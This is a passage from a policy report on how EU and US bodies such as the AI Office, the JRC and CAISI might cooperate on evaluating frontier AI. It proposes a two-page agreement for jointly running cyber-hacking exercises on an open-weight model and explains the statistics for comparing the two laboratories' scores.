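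The AI Office would be an awkward partner for CAISI, because it could hardly promise to ignore evidence that a developer had broken EU law. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) might be a better choice. It does not enforce the AI Act, and the two sides had already announced an arrangement between it and NIST in 2021. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, also reports that the JRC and ENISA are comparing Chinese models, whose files anyone can download, with American and European systems. The JRC is still part of the Commission, so an American official might reasonably ask who else would see the results.

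The Network has continued through one change of administration, and the AI Office ran its first recorded tests in the Network after that change. Membership requires little of a government, but a joint test would require CAISI to commit staff and computers. The AI Office has a similar problem because its small team of testers must also help enforce the Act.

The Network may nevertheless be more valuable after September's statement, because it includes countries that signed, such as Canada and Singapore, as well as the United States, Britain and Japan, which did not. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies.

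**Standards bodies** work slowly, but elections affect them less. Many of the experts who write standards work for companies and universities, so they keep their seats when a president leaves office. Both sides have reasons to take part. The EU needs test methods for the AI Act, and CAISI has orders to secure American dominance of AI standards. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed a dedicated EU taskforce on standards for evaluating general-purpose AI, which could give American experts an obvious counterpart.

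The main drawback of a standard is that a set of hacking exercises can become too easy while a committee is still discussing it. A standard is better suited to specifying what a laboratory must record and report, such as the number of attempts, than which exercises it must use.

GMF suggests that the AI Office develop **contacts with US states** by talking to the agencies that enforce AI laws in California and New York. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to a state emergency office, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is almost identical. Virkkunen has argued that the US is reaching protections like Europe's through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

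In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund took state lawmakers from Utah, Virginia and Massachusetts, one Republican and two Democrats, to Paris and Brussels. The fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* proposes a regular dialogue between state, national and EU legislators, beginning with children's safety and uses of AI that both sides consider unacceptable. It also proposes a shared repository of audit reports and red-teaming results, run by an outside organisation. The repository would be similar to the hub that the Joint Roadmap promised, but more modest, and it would not need federal approval.

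The federal government could still obstruct cooperation between the EU and US states. The December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though many lawyers expect the order to face challenges too. The US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, so any arrangement would have to be informal. The state agencies that GMF names are also not testing laboratories.

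Incident reports would therefore suit this channel better than test methods. The AI Act and California's law both require them, and on 9 October 2026 Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. A company may soon have to report the same event to Brussels, Sacramento and Washington. A common form would save it work and could provide some of the data for the risk tracker that the Joint Roadmap proposed.

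### A minimum agreement for one joint test

If CAISI and the JRC wanted to run the 100 hacking exercises on the same model and compare the results, a Chinese open-weight model would be the easiest choice. The JRC is already testing such models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing rival countries' AI. Neither would need a developer's permission or need to protect an American company's secrets, and the US government could not cut off the JRC's access to a model it had already downloaded.

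The agreement could fit on two pages:

| Clause | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with a checksum (a code calculated from the files) to confirm that both laboratories have the same one |
| Exercises | The same 100, which both laboratories check for errors beforehand |
| Settings | Five attempts per exercise, with identical instructions, tools, token limit, temperature and other sampling settings |
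| Scoring | Written rules for successes, refusals and attempts that a faulty test spoils |
| Results | The share of attempts that succeed, and the share of exercises the model solves at least once |
| Records | A complete log of every attempt, for exchange |
| Comparison | The gap between scores that triggers an investigation |
| Testers | Their qualifications, and a ban on financial interests in the result |
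| Use | Freedom for each side to publish, with no commitment to a common risk threshold |
| Timetable | Dates for the test, the exchange of logs and publication, with a responsible official on each side |

For the clause on testers, the two laboratories could draw on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on an AI Office workshop.

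The rule on refusals can decide the outcome of an evaluation. A model that refuses to attack a computer may be unable to do it or merely unwilling. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what its GPT-6 Astra model could do. This risks overstating the model's ability, while counting refusals as failures risks missing a real danger.

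Suppose the model makes 500 attempts, succeeds in 150 and refuses 110 times. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 38% if they are left out, and 52% if they count as successes. Only the last figure crosses the 50% threshold from the original example. The two laboratories must use the same rule when they compare results, even if they disagree about which is best for regulation. Anyone will be able to use the logs to recalculate the score under another rule.

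They also need to decide how large a gap to tolerate. At a success rate of 30% over 500 attempts, the standard error of each laboratory's score is at most √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. (It is smaller if some exercises are much harder than others, because both laboratories use the same set.) The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points. If the laboratories are doing the same thing, a gap of more than 6 points should occur less than once in 20 comparisons, so 6 points is a reasonable trigger. With only one attempt per exercise, the trigger would have to be about 13 points, and the laboratories could miss a serious error.

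Now suppose the JRC reports 31% and CAISI 22%. The nine-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, so each laboratory scores the other's logs. If the JRC gets 30% from CAISI's logs, the two have applied the scoring rules differently, much as the Network's members did in their first maths test. If the JRC also gets 22%, the model behaved differently in the two laboratories, and they should check the settings, starting with the token limit and the software tools.

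A test like this could be finished in a few months, and the published logs would remain useful even if the next administration ended the arrangement. It would not cover the closed American models that both governments most need to understand. Adding one would require the developer's consent, confidentiality rules and a clause on whether the AI Office could use the results for enforcement. That clause would probably be the hardest to agree on.
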